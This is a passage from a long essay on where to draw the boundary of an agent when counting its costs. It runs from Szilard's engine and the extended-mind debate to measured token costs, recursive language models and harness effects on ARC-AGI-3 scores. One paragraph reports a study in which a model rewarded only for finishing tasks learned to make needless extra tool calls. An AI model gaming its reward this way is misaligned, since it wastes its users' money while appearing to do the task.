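2. Find out which half it is in, and record the answer in one bit of memory.
3. Attach a weight to the partition, so that the particle raises the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty side.
4. Take the partition out once it reaches the end wall.

A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up this pressure while the particle's space grows from half the box, V₀/2, to the whole box, V₀, gives the work it does:

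> W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The energy enters the box as heat from the surroundings. After the fourth step, the particle can move through the whole box again and the operator can start over. But the second law of thermodynamics rules out any cycle whose only effect is to turn heat from surroundings at one temperature into work.

But the cycle also leaves a record in the memory that wasn't there before. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Szilard's box shows why. A particle in the left half can stand for 0 and one in the right half for 1. To reset the bit to 0 without knowing its value, the operator can remove the partition and push the particle into the left half with a piston. This takes as much work as the expansion yielded. In general, a reset turns two possible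 states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Under the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much.

Szilard himself thought the measurement dissipated the missing energy. In 1982, Charles Bennett, also of IBM, argued that measuring can in principle be done without dissipating energy, because copying an answer into a blank memory doesn't merge any states. On his account, the operator must dissipate energy when it resets the memory for the next cycle.

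| Step | Counting the box and the weight | Counting the memory as well |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | 0 | 0 |
| Expansion | gain of kT ln 2 | gain of kT ln 2 |
| Resetting the memory | left out | loss of at least kT ln 2 |
| Total | gain of kT ln 2 | no gain |

The operator can put off spending energy on erasure if it has plenty of blank memory. With a blank gigabyte, it could run eight billion cycles before it had to erase anything. Blank memory is therefore a kind of fuel, though a weak one. The gigabyte would yield about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, enough to lift a mosquito by a thousandth of a millimetre.

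The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton criticised this resolution in two papers in 1998 and 1999. They argued that if we assume the second law holds for the operator and the box together, the engine can't break it, and information adds nothing to the proof. If we don't assume this, Landauer's principle needs independent support. They also described an operator that seems to avoid erasure by following one of two routines, depending on the bit. Each routine deals with a known value, so it can reset the memory to 0 without a general erasure.

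Bennett replied in 2003 that both routines have to lead back into the same next cycle, and that merging two paths of a program discards a bit just as erasure does. He granted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it still explains where the energy is used. The engine shows that if the second law holds for the box and memory together, anyone who leaves out the memory will record a gain in usable energy that doesn't exist. Because this argument assumes the second law, it isn't independent proof that discarding information takes energy.

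In *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014), Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer measured the work needed to erase a bit. Their bit was a microscopic particle in water. A computer tracked its position and applied electric forces that imitated a landscape with two valleys, one for 0 and one for 1. For slow erasures, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a theoretical minimum of kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. When they moved the particle in similar ways without merging the two states, the work was close to zero.

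Even this measurement depends on a boundary. The 0.71 kT is the work the forces did on the particle. It excludes the electricity used by the computer and tracking equipment, which was vastly greater. Counting only the work on the particle is right for testing Landauer's principle, but an estimate of the laboratory's electricity use would have to include the equipment.

### Counting a notebook as part of its owner

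The accounts for Szilard's engine balance once the line goes around everything that changes. People rely on so many things that such a line around a person would take in much of the world, so philosophers have looked for a narrower rule. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) propose one based on function, under which a process in the world is part of someone's thinking if it would clearly count as part of it had it happened in the head. Other philosophers call this the parity principle.

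"The Extended Mind" compares three ways of rotating a Tetris piece: in the imagination, on the screen with a button, and, for a future player, with a fast brain implant. The implant seems to be part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same computational work, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull, when whether that location matters is the question at issue.

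Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook where he writes down what he learns. He looks up the address in it and goes to the museum too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook guides his actions just as memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if everything inside his head had been the same.

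Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case of a mind extending beyond the body. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. For most people the Internet would lack several of these features, though some computer files might have them. They count a notebook that qualifies as part of Otto himself, whom they describe as a combination of an organism and outside resources.

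The visible paths in the second section's grid experiments are a harder case. A learner could come to rely on such a path constantly, but the researchers drew it, so the learner never endorsed what it recorded. Whether the path is inside or outside the agent then depends on whether endorsement is required, which is the one feature Clark and Chalmers are unsure about.

Clark and Chalmers argue partly from simplicity. One could explain Otto's walk by saying that he wanted to visit the museum, believed the address was in his notebook, and read it there. They find the extra step pointless because the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, just as one wouldn't mention Inga's beliefs about her own memory. Leaving out the step is reasonable when explaining where Otto went, but someone who wants to know how long he took needs to include it. A ten-second lookup takes ten seconds whether it counts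 as access time or, with the notebook inside the line, as internal time.

### The pencil that didn't think

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a coupling-constitution fallacy, in which they conclude that an object is part of a thinker's mind because the two interact closely. They point out that nerve cells constantly act on muscles without being part of them.

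Adams and Aizawa argue that the nature of a process makes it cognitive. They propose that cognition involves non-derived content, meaning that its symbols don't get their meaning from a convention. People agreed on what the words in Otto's notebook mean. No community could do the same for the firing of particular brain cells, since nobody can yet pick out those cells and assign them a meaning. Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information by different principles from notebooks or DVD players. They present this as a claim about how things happen to be, so they don't say that a mind could never extend beyond the brain.

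Defenders have answered in several ways. Menary (2010), in *The Extended Mind*, distinguishes two kinds of coupling. If a diary entry only prompts someone to remember an appointment, the diary influences the memory without being part of it. But if consulting the diary and brain processes continuously shape each other, and together govern what the person does next, Menary counts them as one process. He also stresses that the parity principle is about function. A notebook can differ from a brain in every physical respect and still do a job in someone's thinking, and it may be useful because it differs.

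Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to failures of communication. He later suggested, in a passage that *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) quotes, that coupling mainly establishes ownership. Dense interaction helps explain why the two halves of a brain form one system instead of two separate processors. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* replies that owning something doesn't settle whether it is a tool or a part of one's thinking.

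Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's objections. But an account of costs doesn't have to settle this dispute. It mostly needs to establish who owns what, because the owner of a notebook has to buy it, carry it and keep it up to date even if it is only a tool. Adams and Aizawa's point matters more when someone gives credit for an ability, since the fact that a mathematician can do longer sums with pencil and paper is no evidence that the pencil can add.

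Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical of counting costs in this way. They want to study how an agent and its environment come to work well together, and they object that treating a notebook as a place to offload computation requires the agent to perceive all the relevant costs. It also replaces one hard optimisation problem with another, because deciding what to offload itself takes computation. Many practical methods for choosing computations cut this regress short by looking only one step ahead. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead propose a drive towards "coherence" between agent and environment, but so far they have only sketched the mathematics, which gives no way to tell whether a notebook is worth maintaining.

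### Does a notebook do what memory does?

Clark and Chalmers use features of Otto's notebook to argue that it works like Inga's memory. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, checks these features against psychological research and finds that Inga's memory lacks most of them.

| Feature of the notebook | What Michaelian reports about human memory | His modified criterion |
|---|---|---|
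| Constant access | Compatible with the research | Unchanged |
| Information directly available | Much of it is inaccessible at any given moment | At least some is available in the right conditions |
| Automatic acceptance | People judge what they retrieve and reject some of it | The agent decides what to accept, and trusts at least some of it |
| Stored because the agent accepted it | People also store relevant things that they never believed | Stored according to its relevance to the agent |

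Otto's notebook passes the modified test too. He accepts everything he reads there, but that is his choice, and he presumably writes down only what matters to him. Michaelian still objects that neither list captures the constructive nature of human memory, which changes information when storing and retrieving it and combines pieces of different experiences. He argues that simply preserving information isn't one of memory's functions, only a means to this construction. Because a notebook is designed to keep entries as they are, he concludes that external memory isn't memory.

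As Michaelian says, this doesn't refute the extended mind thesis. The parity principle requires only that the notebook do something that would count as cognitive inside the head, and faithful storage would qualify. Unlike the psychological findings in the table, his conclusion depends on a theory of what human memory evolved to do, which he admits is somewhat speculative.

Those findings show that recall inside the head also uses resources. Searching a large memory takes time, and Michaelian explains forgetting partly by the need to keep the search fast. People also spend effort judging whether a memory is real, for example by asking themselves where it came from, which resembles checking an answer from outside. Otto would therefore still need to check his notebook's entries if the line were moved outwards to include it, although the checking would go by a different name.

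### Counting the program but not the paper

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, puts the line in a different place. The measure, intelligence density, compares what a system S can do with how long its description is:

> I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs S can produce, where two outputs are independent if neither helps predict the other. C(S) is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify S. In Choi's terms, the system knows its subject if C(S) stays fixed while N(S) keeps growing as the problems get larger, so that the density grows without limit. If C(S) grows along with the number of answers, the system has only memorised them.

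For example, a multiplication table for all pairs of numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. At 14 bits each, they take 140,000 bits, for a density of about 0.0001. Choi estimates that the usual school method takes about 800 bits, including the table for single digits. Its density is about 0.017 on the same problems and rises to 0.83 for 100-digit numbers, with no change to the method. A full table for 100-digit numbers would exceed any possible storage.

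The method needs somewhere to write, though. Choi imagines a man who can only add single digits and carry. To multiply 3 by 4, he adds 3 to a running total on a scratchpad and keeps count beside it until he reaches 4. Longer multiplications take more steps and more paper, but no new rules. The scratchpad is working memory, which Choi leaves out of C(S). Similarly, the machine from the second section that crosses out brackets has a few fixed rules and a row of any length to write on.

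However, Choi also writes that the line goes around everything that contributes to the output. The scratchpad surely contributes, since the man can't do long multiplications without it. The two statements are compatible if C(S) measures only what is there before the work begins, and Choi does say that for a Turing machine C(S) measures the contents of the tape before the run. Blank paper then adds almost nothing because there is nothing on it to describe. A page with a multiplication table already printed on it adds the length of the table, even though the page is outside the man's head. On this reading, Otto's addresses count towards C(S), and so would the advice that a physical oracle stores in the position of its tip.

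Under this reading, the line separates what was there beforehand from what the system writes while it works. That is a sensible way to tell knowing from memorising, but it leaves out most of what an agent uses up. It doesn't count blank memory, which was the fuel in Szilard's engine, or time. Suppose the man has to multiply two 20-digit numbers. Working digit by digit, he needs at most 180 additions of long numbers. Adding the first number over and over, as he did with 3 and 4, could take 10²⁰ additions, or about 3,000 years at a billion a second. The two methods have descriptions of similar length, so their intelligence densities are similar too.

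### Requiring the computation to happen

Kosoy's account of agents with an attached computer starts from the physical world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that agents like AIXI judge a theory's simplicity by how easily it describes their own observations. Physicists call a theory simple if it has short equations for particles or fields. Equations for the colour of every point on someone's retina would be very complicated, even in a universe with simple laws. An agent that judges simplicity by its own observations treats its position in the universe as special.

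Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of programs, and the agent's own source code is one of the programs the world may run. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world's physical state depends on the program's output. For example, a pocket calculator that has just computed 12 × 12 would show something else if the answer were different, while a stone would be the same either way.

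The theory needs a way to record which computations the world has carried out. The fourth section introduced Γ, the set of all possible ways to assign an output to every program. Kosoy attaches a subset of Γ to each possible state of the world. This subset, written α, contains the assignments that the physical facts leave open. If the world has run only program P, and P printed 7, then every member of α assigns 7 to P, but the members disagree about all other programs.

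Suppose that an agent's history says that its envelope, the attached computer, ran P and got 7, and then ran Q and got 3. For such an agent to exist, Kosoy requires two things:

- The world runs the agent's source code.
- Every member of α agrees with the results in the agent's history.

In this example, the second condition fails because α still contains assignments in which Q prints something other than 3. If the computer's owner correctly guessed 3, the agent received a correct answer, but there was no agent with a working envelope of that kind.

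Stating the second condition requires specifying how the agent's commands and observations correspond to programs and outputs. Kosoy calls this correspondence the envelope's semantics and makes it part of the agent's identity, along with the source code. Two robots could therefore behave identically towards the outside world and still be different agents if only one of them runs simulations before it moves. Kosoy suggests that what an agent does with its envelope reflects, in a sense, its conscious thoughts.

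This helps with a problem in recognising agents from their behaviour. Any system can be described as perfectly pursuing a goal that rewards exactly what the system does. Kosoy therefore rates an agent's intelligence by how unlikely a random policy is to serve the goal equally well, with simple policies more likely to be drawn. If the chance is one in a thousand, the agent scores about ten bits. The score can depend on how much computing resources cost. In that case, the envelope's power also characterises the agent's intelligence.

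Kosoy notes that the condition on α may be too weak. It holds if the owner guesses Q's output correctly and a stranger on another continent happens to run Q, even though the stranger's computation had no effect on the agent. Kosoy also considers a penalty for complicated semantics. Without one, someone might be able to credit a very simple device with a powerful envelope by interpreting its signals in a contrived way. There is also no natural measure of an envelope's power yet.

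### One rented computer, three accounts

The three rules give different accounts of the same piece of work. Suppose that a delivery company has a one-megabyte program on an office laptop. Every night, it sends the next day's addresses to a large rented computer, which searches for good routes for two hours and sends back the best. The program then spends a minute checking that the routes visit every address on time. The figures for one night are invented:

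| | Laptop | Rented computer |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 2 minutes, including the check | 2 hours |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹² | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Working memory | 1 gigabyte | 2 terabytes |
| Electricity | Very little | 20 kilowatt-hours |
| Payment | None | $40 in rent |

Applying each rule gives the following results.

| Rule | What the agent is | What it spent |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers: the role a thing plays | The program and laptop, plus the rented computer if the program relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook | 1.2 × 10¹² operations, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ with the rented computer |
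| Choi: the description before the work begins | The program, plus anything already stored for it on the rented computer | 8 million bits of description or more, and nothing for the night's work |
| Kosoy: code, envelope and computations that really happen | The program's code together with the rented computer as its envelope | No single total, but a score for each price of computation and a separate statement of the envelope's power |

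The parity principle favours counting the rented computer as part of the agent, since the search for routes would count as part of the planning if it ran on the laptop. The features of Otto's case count against including it, because the program doesn't accept the routes automatically. If the company removed the check, the case for including the rented computer would be stronger. Including it would raise the agent's own operations six-million-fold, although the company would only have become less careful. Under this rule, anyone who judged an agent by its internal operations alone would have a reason to prefer the careful program, but the reason would be that it had fewer internal operations rather than that it checked the routes.

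Adams and Aizawa's test probably wouldn't distinguish the laptop from the rented computer. The symbols in both get their meaning from programmers, so neither would count as thinking.

Under Choi's rule, the length of the description depends on what the rented computer held that afternoon. If it already stored a 100-gigabyte road map for the program, the description would be about 100,000 times as long as the program alone. If the laptop instead sent the map each night along with the addresses, the search would be the same, but one could call the map part of the question and leave it out of the description.

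Kosoy's rule is the only one of the three that depends directly on whether the rented computer did the work. Suppose the provider saves money by returning last week's routes with a few changes, and the routes pass the check. The company still pays $40, but no new search takes place, so an agent whose envelope ran that search wouldn't exist, even though the vans leave on time. The company might not mind until it wanted to know how good the routes could be after a real two-hour search.

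None of these lines changes the data centre's electricity use of twenty kilowatt-hours, or 72 million joules. Even if every operation erased 64 bits, Landauer's minimum for the whole night would be about 1.3 joules, less than one 50-millionth of that. The minimum energy for erasure is therefore a tiny part of the total, although it determines whether Szilard's engine produces net work.

For accounting purposes, the company can choose any of the three lines as long as it also records what crosses the line. With the line around the laptop, the two-hour wait and the $40 rent are access costs, and the one-minute check is a checking cost. If the rent doesn't cover all of the provider's electricity, the rest is a third-party cost. With the line around both machines, the search is internal time, but the rent still counts as a cost because the company doesn't own the computer. Changing the line partway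 through a comparison makes the results misleading. If a rival ran the same search on its own machine, it would report 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, while the renting company, counting only its laptop, would report 1.2 × 10¹². The renting company would look millions of times more efficient even though both used the same electricity.

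## What do measurements on tool-using language models show?

The delivery company's figures were invented, but people pay real money to run language models with tools. A language model reads and writes text in tokens. To use a tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. A surrounding program, the harness, recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the text and continues. The user pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, sometimes pays a fee for the tool, and waits while the tool runs.

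### Reading the same text again

In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness sends it the whole history again after every tool call. Suppose that a task description takes 1,000 tokens and each call adds another 1,000, of which the model writes 200 and the tool returns 800. The model reads 1,000 tokens before its first call, 2,000 before its second and so on. Over n calls, it reads

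> 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. The table uses the prices of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which the programmer Simon Willison gives as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

| Calls | Tokens read | Charge for writing | Charge for reading | Charge for reading with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | $0.50 | $12.75 | $1.73 |
| 100 | 5.1 million | $1 | $50.50 | $5.95 |
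| 200 | 20.1 million | $2 | $201 | $21.90 |

Doubling the number of calls doubles the charge for writing but roughly quadruples the charge for reading. The last column assumes that the provider caches the results of its earlier computation and charges a tenth of the normal price for tokens it has already processed. At 200 calls, caching cuts the charge for reading to about a ninth, but that charge still grows almost with the square of the number of calls.

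The computation grows in a similar way. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, computation grows with the square of the text's length and memory grows in proportion to it (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025, *To Infinity and Beyond*). A cache avoids repeating earlier computation, but each new token still has to interact with all the earlier ones.

A harness can limit the growth by compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a summary. If it keeps the history to 20,000 tokens or fewer, the model reads at most 4 million tokens over 200 calls. But the summary may leave out something the model needs later, and the cache can't be reused for any text that has changed.

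Fees and waiting add up more simply. At one cent and three seconds per call, 200 calls add $2 and ten minutes.

### Any computation, one prompt at a time

A language model that can read only a limited amount of text and always writes the most likely next token is a finite automaton, so it can't check brackets in rows of every length. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this limit. He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and didn't change its weights. The memory is a dictionary that stores a piece of text under each name. The system works in cycles:

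1. A short program fetches the current instruction from memory and inserts any stored values that it refers to.
2. The model reads this text and writes a few assignments, such as a new value for a memory cell and the name of the next instruction.
3. The program stores these values and starts the next cycle, unless the next instruction is to halt.

The program that passes text back and forth does only work that a finite automaton could do, so it doesn't supply the extra power. Schuurmans wrote one instruction for each state of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if the current cell contains 0, the model has to leave the 0, move one cell to the right and go to state B. One of the 15 states does the same thing for both symbols, so there are 29 different cases. Schuurmans tested all of them, and the model gave the right output each time. No other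 case can come up, so the system can carry out any computation if it has enough memory and time.

That result doesn't account for how much computation each step takes. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 10¹² per token for this model, and each prompt contains at least several hundred tokens. One step of the simulated machine therefore takes more than 10¹⁴ operations, while an ordinary processor could do it in a handful of operations. Schuurmans also describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

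The later paper *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports that a language model can be computationally universal without an external memory, though it accepts that such additions have practical benefits. The useful question is therefore how many resources a tool saves.

### Storing facts or looking them up

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) compares two kinds of model on factual recall. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and a country. One kind of model has to store the values in its weights, while the other learns to write a database query and copy the result into its answer.

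They prove that a model without the database needs a number of parameters at least proportional to the number of facts. If there are F facts with 256 possible values each, there are 2^(8F) possible sets of facts. A model with P parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16P) possible settings. To be able to learn any set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each set, so P must be at least F/2, which is half a million parameters for a million facts.

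With the database, a model of fixed size is enough however many people it covers. The model only has to learn how to turn a question into a query, and that is the same for every name. (The fixed size may still depend on how many different attributes people can ask about.)

The experiments agree with both theorems. In slides on this work, Odonnat (2026) describes training small language models on databases of up to about 100,000 facts to find the smallest model that could recall 95% of the facts. The required size rose in proportion to the number of facts without the tool, but with the tool it stopped rising once the database was large enough.

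Below that point, the tool saved little. Models with access to it still memorised the facts at first and did badly on databases they hadn't seen in training. They learned the general rule for writing queries only when there were more facts to learn. Facts that depend on one another also take fewer parameters to store, so a database helps most with unrelated facts.

The database still has to store every fact, and each lookup makes the answer longer. Suppose a model with 100,000 parameters can look up an answer in 70 tokens, and a model that memorises the facts answers in 20 tokens but needs one more parameter for each fact, on top of the same 100,000. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two models use the same amount per answer at 250,000 facts. With fewer facts, memorising takes less computation per answer, even before counting the database's computation.

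*T1* (2025) applies a similar argument to checking whether a + b = c for numbers below M. According to its theorem, a model without a tool has to memorise an amount of information that grows with M³, while a model with a checking tool needs to memorise none. This probably overstates how much memorisation the tool avoids, because the lower bound treats the sums as a table. A model that had learned the ordinary method of addition would need only a few rules.

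### Models with a fixed memory

Transformers keep more in memory as the text gets longer. State space models such as Mamba compress the text into a state of fixed size, so their memory use and computation per token stay the same at any length. Malach and colleagues ask what such models can do with tools.

They call a task long-form if the number of different outputs needed to cover a given share α of the cases grows without limit as the task gets harder. Their first theorem is that a model with fixed memory eventually gets at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases wrong on such a task, even if it can write out its reasoning at any length or call a tool once. Addition is long-form for every α, however small, so the model's error rate rises towards 100% as the numbers get longer.

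This is because everything the model writes depends on its state after it has read the question and any tool result. With 20 bits, that state can take about a million values, while the sum of two random ten-digit numbers can take billions, so the model would be right at most about once in 10,000 cases.

The limit disappears if the model can call a memory tool any number of times. Malach and colleagues prove that for every task a Turing machine can perform, there is training data from which a simple learner can pick up the task at all lengths, up to a small error rate. The model uses the outside memory as a tape and learns the machine's rules from examples. This theorem, like Schuurmans's, puts no limit on the number of steps. The examples must also show the model exactly what to do, and the learner in the proof matches strings instead of using the usual training methods.

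Malach and colleagues gave models a memory tool that let them place a pointer in the text, move it by one token and read the token there. They trained the models on worked examples of addition with at most five digits. Mamba and an older design, the LSTM, then added 1,000-digit numbers without error, while a transformer with the same training failed on longer numbers. The next table gives the largest problem size at which each model still got more than about 5% right, on tasks with training examples of up to ten digits, ten graph nodes or eight disks.

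| Task | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 1,000 digits (100%) | 500 digits (100%) | 20 digits (79%) |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 1,000 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Evaluating a graph of logical operations, with a search tool | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 1,000 nodes (100%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |

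The Tower of Hanoi result for Mamba is the best of ten training runs. That puzzle is harder to extend because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 255 for eight disks to 4,095 for twelve.

Models trained to add without a tool, or with only one tool call, improved little or not at all on sums longer than those in their training. The first theorem probably doesn't explain this, because a 1,000-digit sum takes up only about 3,300 bits and the state of a typical network can hold much more. More likely, short examples don't teach a model to carry out a long calculation internally, whereas the pointer breaks the calculation into steps that are the same at every length.

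The pointer moves one token at a time, so adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes thousands of commands, while a calculator would need one call. But the model's work per token doesn't grow with the history, so doubling the number of commands only doubles the total work.

Malach and colleagues also tested models on the more practical task of fixing a bug in a small program spread over several files. They trained Mamba and Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on about 100,000 recorded attempts from each of three agents, with programs of up to 16 functions. When the models learned from a capable coding agent, Pythia did better on small programs, with a success rate above 90%. Mamba held up better on programs larger than any in its training if it had learned to run the code and fix it in stages. It failed on large programs if it had learned to read all the files at once and then write every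 change.

### Keeping a long text outside the model

Transformers can also leave a long text outside their context and read only the parts they need. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a system in which the harness stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search or split the text, and this code can call a language model on each piece. The main model receives only a short extract of what the code prints, while the full results stay in the Python session.

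Separate sub-calls also reduce rereading. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the contexts as a stack of frames. The model reads only the top frame and passes only its answer to the frame below. In the example at the start of this section, 100 tool calls in one history required reading 5.05 million tokens. If ten sub-calls handle ten tool calls each and return 1,000 tokens each, the total falls to about 0.6 million.

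Zhang and colleagues compared methods on four tasks. CodeQA consists of questions about a body of code, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that need evidence from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires labelling and counting nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of lines. GPT-5 did the main work, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average charge per task. Depth is the number of levels of sub-calls allowed.

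| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0, $0.13 | 0, text too long | 44.0, $0.14 | 0.1, $0.16 |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0, $1.31 | 70.5, $0.57 | 46.0, $0.13 | 0.1, $0.13 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 88.0, $0.44 | 36.0, $0.37 | 43.9, $0.69 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0, $0.11 | 91.3, $0.99 | 56.0, $0.43 | 58.0, $0.33 |
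| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0, $0.15 | 92.0, $0.51 | 58.0, $0.51 | 76.0, $0.39 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the gain comes from storing the text outside the model, since it already appears at depth 0, where there are no sub-calls. Sub-calls help most where the answer depends on the whole text. A summary is nearly useless for comparing pairs of lines because it drops the details to be compared. On OOLONG, the score rises by 12 points at depth 1, but the average charge triples. With only 50 tasks, that gain amounts to about six of them.

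The charge also varied widely between runs. At depth 1 on OOLONG, its standard deviation was $0.85, twice the average. Zhang and colleagues report that the median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. For instance, nine runs at $0.10 and one at $3.40 have a median of $0.10 and an average of $0.43. Someone paying for thousands of runs has to budget for the average.

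They also measured running times, but these varied widely and depended on the machine and on delays in the provider's service. Their system runs sub-calls one at a time, so running several at once would shorten the wait without changing the token charge.

### When more calls or more thinking don't help

Deeper recursion made some results worse. The open model Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3, while the average charge rose from $0.18 to $1.65. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes more of them than GPT-5, and each added level gives it more chances to pass a failed result to the level above.

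A tool can also lead a model to use a poor method. On a set of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6. Its score on chess problems rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. With recursion and hints about how to divide up the problems, the model scored higher in all five subjects than it did without recursion.

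*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) found that setting a model to reason longer lowered its accuracy in the majority of runs. The study tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The result is stronger evidence than a single bad case, but the models date from 2025, and newer ones may use the extra reasoning better.

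A larger allowance of tool calls doesn't improve results by itself either. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) finds that web-search agents soon stop improving as the limit on calls rises, and attributes this to a lack of "budget awareness". The paper adds a small component to the harness, the Budget Tracker, which continually shows the agent how much budget it has left. A fuller version also changes how the agent plans and checks its work as the budget runs down. Measured by combined token and tool charges, the agents that tracked their budget got better results for the same spending.

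Some of the waste comes from training. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) compares rewards for models that learn to use tools. A model rewarded only for completing tasks learned to make too many calls. Under that reward, a model that makes ten calls gets full marks as long as they include the two the task needed. This is much as the theory of the value of computation would predict for an agent that faces no penalty for making a call. A model rewarded only for precise calls left tasks unfinished. The best results came from a reward that balanced completion and precision.

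### One model with two scores

The harness can affect a result more than the amount of reasoning does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In July 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the setup. OpenAI got a much higher score by keeping the model's reasoning between actions and compacting old text. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied that it uses the same setup for every provider to keep comparisons fair.

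When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both kinds of setup. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. The table rounds the charges to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Charge, Standard | Charge, Adapter |
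|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. According to the article, Astra's 99.9% should not be compared with Sol's 7.8% because the harnesses differed.

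The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, partly because they avoided getting stuck. But even across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. In the Standard harness, the model probably had to work out again much of what it hadn't written down.

In both harnesses, the run with maximum reasoning effort cost the least. A model that thinks less before each move may need more moves, and each one adds the cost of rereading its history. This contradicts the pattern Kapoor and Stroebl found, so the best amount of reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task. Scores didn't rise steadily with effort either. In the Standard harness, low effort scored only half as high as none.

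The right score depends on what one wants to know. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions. The adapter measures what a customer gets from the model together with the provider's own memory system, part of which outsiders can't inspect. Other harnesses add more. In one that let Astra run its own code, it wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted the movements of guards, and ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents, and its developers claim 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with their harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The comparison is fair only if they used the same games.

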